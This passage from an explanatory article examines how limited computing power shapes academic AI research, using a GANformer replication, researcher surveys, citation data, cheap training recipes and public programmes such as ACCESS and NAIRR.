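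They made every part of the experiment smaller. They used two sets of images instead of four, and one of the two, a collection of cartoon faces, was not in the original study. They cut the resolution from 256 × 256 pixels to 64 × 64 for the cartoons and 128 × 128 for photographs of faces. They kept StyleGAN2 as a baseline and dropped the other four. They showed each model 300,000 images during training, while by their account the developers of StyleGAN2 had used up to 70 million. Their total is about 1 per cent of even the 25 million that Karras and colleagues report for faces.

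| Model | Average FID in the original paper | FID on cartoons in the replication |
|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 | 11.29 | 24.77 |
| GANformer, attention in one direction | 10.29 | 28.11 |
| GANformer, attention in both directions | 7.22 | 27.08 |

StyleGAN2 ranked last in the original paper and first in the replication, but this cannot show that the original result was wrong. The replication used different data and a different resolution, stopped far short of full training, and reported no measure of spread. It is a fairer test of the claim that the GANformer learns faster than StyleGAN2, because the original paper also reports scores after 200,000 and 500,000 images. Adorni and colleagues saw no such advantage in the published design, and each training step took longer than in StyleGAN2.

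The effects of leaving out ablations take longer to appear. Khandelwal and colleagues give the example of CLIP, a 2021 model from OpenAI that learns to match images with captions. Researchers at first credited much of its success to its loss function, but more controlled experiments published in 2023 showed that the loss mattered less than they had thought. In the meantime, other groups had built on the original explanation. University labs are a natural place for such checks, but many groups choose not to run controlled experiments that involve pretraining.

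Repeated seeds and well-tuned baselines are the easiest things to cut, because a paper can look complete without them. A student with eleven runs can save four or five by not tuning the baseline, but the new method then has the advantage of a larger search. A small compute budget can therefore lead to wrong conclusions as well as delays.

Reviewers, however, often ask for more experiments. In the 2021 survey, 30.1 per cent of respondents had received requests in the previous three years for experiments they could not afford, and about two thirds of the answers to a follow-up question called the criticism unjustified. One additional baseline, tuned over five values on the eight-V100 machine, takes 52 days, while conferences usually allow a week or two for a reply. Of the respondents asked about remedies, 83.7 per cent wanted reviewers to justify such requests. In the paper that Allaway excerpts,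 Varoquaux, Luccioni and Whittaker argue that these demands make university laboratories dependent on companies, which have the computing power to meet them.

Researchers also choose different questions. In the 2024 survey, 70 to 80 per cent of academics used their GPUs for fine-tuning, running finished models or training small ones, and 57 per cent used them for analysing models. Only 17 per cent pretrained models, all with fewer than a billion weights. Of the papers Hao and colleagues classified, 48.7 per cent were about using finished models, 36.1 per cent about fine-tuning and similar work, and 13.3 per cent about pretraining.

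It is hard to say how much of this shift was forced by a lack of compute. Studying finished models became far more worthwhile once good ones existed, so the share of research doing this would have grown even with unlimited GPUs. In the 2024 survey, though, most respondents wanted to run more compute-intensive experiments than their hardware allowed. It is less clear whether researchers have also moved into theory, because Hao and colleagues' categories don't include it.

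### The case that computing is not the main limit

*Resource Democratization*, by Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, reports an older survey that asked more than 400 American AI researchers whether computing holds them back. According to CSET, the Georgetown University centre that ran the survey, more respondents named talent than computing as important to a project's success, and respondents would also spend extra money on talent first. When they rejected a project, a lack of data was a more common reason than a lack of computing. Academics spent less on computing than people in industry did, but the two groups differed little in how much computing they used or how much they worried about it.

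The survey is good evidence that a shortage of GPUs does not delay most AI research, but weaker evidence that access to computing has no effect on what people study. Someone who has never had more than four GPUs probably does not consider pretraining a large model, and so never rejects such a project for lack of computing.

Citation data are consistent with the survey. Chen and colleagues found that from 2020 to 2023 the 20 per cent of papers with the most powerful hardware accounted for 84 to 90 per cent of reported computing speed but 27 to 32 per cent of citations. Ten times as much hardware was associated with a rise of 3.5 percentile points in citation rank, and hardware explained an additional 0.4 per cent of the variation between papers. Hao and colleagues also found a positive link between hardware and citations, which was stronger for computing speed than for the number of GPUs.

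A researcher with four GPUs can therefore do influential work. But both analyses cover only papers that were written, so they miss studies abandoned for lack of computing power. A paper's largest set-up also indicates only how fast the machine was, not how many hours the project took.

The cost of getting a given result has also fallen, partly because of work by small teams. Khandelwal and colleagues list several low-cost recipes from 2021 to 2024. Four groups trained variants of BERT, Google's 2018 language model, on one to eight GPUs in times ranging from an hour to a day. One researcher trained a version of T5, another Google model, in a day on a single A100. Another team trained a diffusion model in three days on eight H100s. Those 576 GPU-hours would cost about $1,600 at October's transaction price, roughly the current cost of a StyleGAN2 run on V100s.

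Most of these teams changed the model, the optimiser or the training objective to save time, so they reached the same level of quality without reproducing the original model. The one-day figure also leaves out the experiments needed to find each recipe. Later users benefit from those experiments without paying for them, as Kyutai did from published work when it trained its ordinary language model. It is still unclear whether this lets whole organisations catch up cheaply, since Denain and Wu's comparison of three companies was inconclusive.

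Open weights reduce computing costs for universities and small teams more than any training recipe does. Lee and colleagues cite a test in which one ordinary graphics card fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, an improved BERT, on about 400,000 sentence pairs in seven minutes. At that speed, trying five learning rates with five seeds each would take about three hours. Repeated searches are not prohibitive for work like this, and a student with a single GPU has no good reason to skip them. Fine-tuning a model with 7 billion weights takes far longer, but still much less time than training it from scratch.

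Some useful work needs hardly any training. The most useful finding in the GANformer replication came from comparing the paper with the developers' released code and models. The paper puts attention in both the generator and the discriminator, but Adorni and colleagues found that none of the released models used it in the discriminator. The code's optimiser settings also differed from the paper's. They then trained a hybrid with attention only in the generator, as the released models implied. On cartoons it scored 19.09 against StyleGAN2's 24.77, where lower is better. On photographs of faces the advantage almost vanished, at 39.73 against 40.22.

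Large teams can make such work easier by publishing what they trained. In 2021, 75.6 per cent of Lee and colleagues' respondents said that small versions of large models would help them. Bertsch and colleagues released copies of each of their 26 models saved at 38 points in training, so that others can study early training without spending the 170,000 hours again.

### Public computing programmes

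Governments also provide researchers with computing time. In the United States, the ACCESS programme allocates time on national research computers, approving small requests quickly and putting large ones through competitive review. Allen and Taufer report that it has served more than 2,000 institutions. The pilot of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) supported about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years.

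The award that funds ACCESS ends in 2027. In September 2026 the National Science Foundation gave $35 million for a NAIRR operations centre, led by the San Diego Supercomputer Center, which is now working out how a permanent resource should run. The money is not for GPU time, but if it were all spent on renting H100s at $2.74 an hour, it would buy 12.8 million GPU-hours, about one and a half times what the Allen Institute used on its own cluster for Olmo 3.

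Dividing that equally among 900 teams would give each about 14,200 hours. One run of Pythia with 1 billion weights takes about 770 hours on H100s, so each team could do 18 runs, enough for a modest search. With the same hours, a team could train only two of Bertsch and colleagues' 26 models. An equal division would therefore suit tuning small models, but ablations at 7 billion weights need a few large allocations, which would leave less for everyone else.

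Concentrated access to European machines makes large projects possible. BigScience used 3.46 million GPU-hours on France's Jean Zay for BLOOM and its experiments, about 20 times as many as the 26-model study, though on older chips. Jean Zay's H100 section has 1,456 GPUs and could run all 26 models in about five days if it did nothing else. A Swiss respondent to the 2024 survey expected 1,000 H100s for the country's universities, but Khandelwal and colleagues found there were 10,000. Another respondent, at an American liberal arts college, had only four gaming cards in a desktop computer.

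From 2014 to 2023, researchers at the most research-intensive American universities accounted for 71 per cent of the users of national computing resources and about three quarters of the computing time. Smaller institutions have fewer staff to help with applications, and their researchers often teach more. Allen and Taufer point to a $293 million federal call for AI projects in science, which opened in March 2026 with a first deadline about six weeks later. Universities with established teams and grant offices could respond quickly. The share of proposals funded by the National Science Foundation fell from 26 to 19 per cent in the 2025 financial year.
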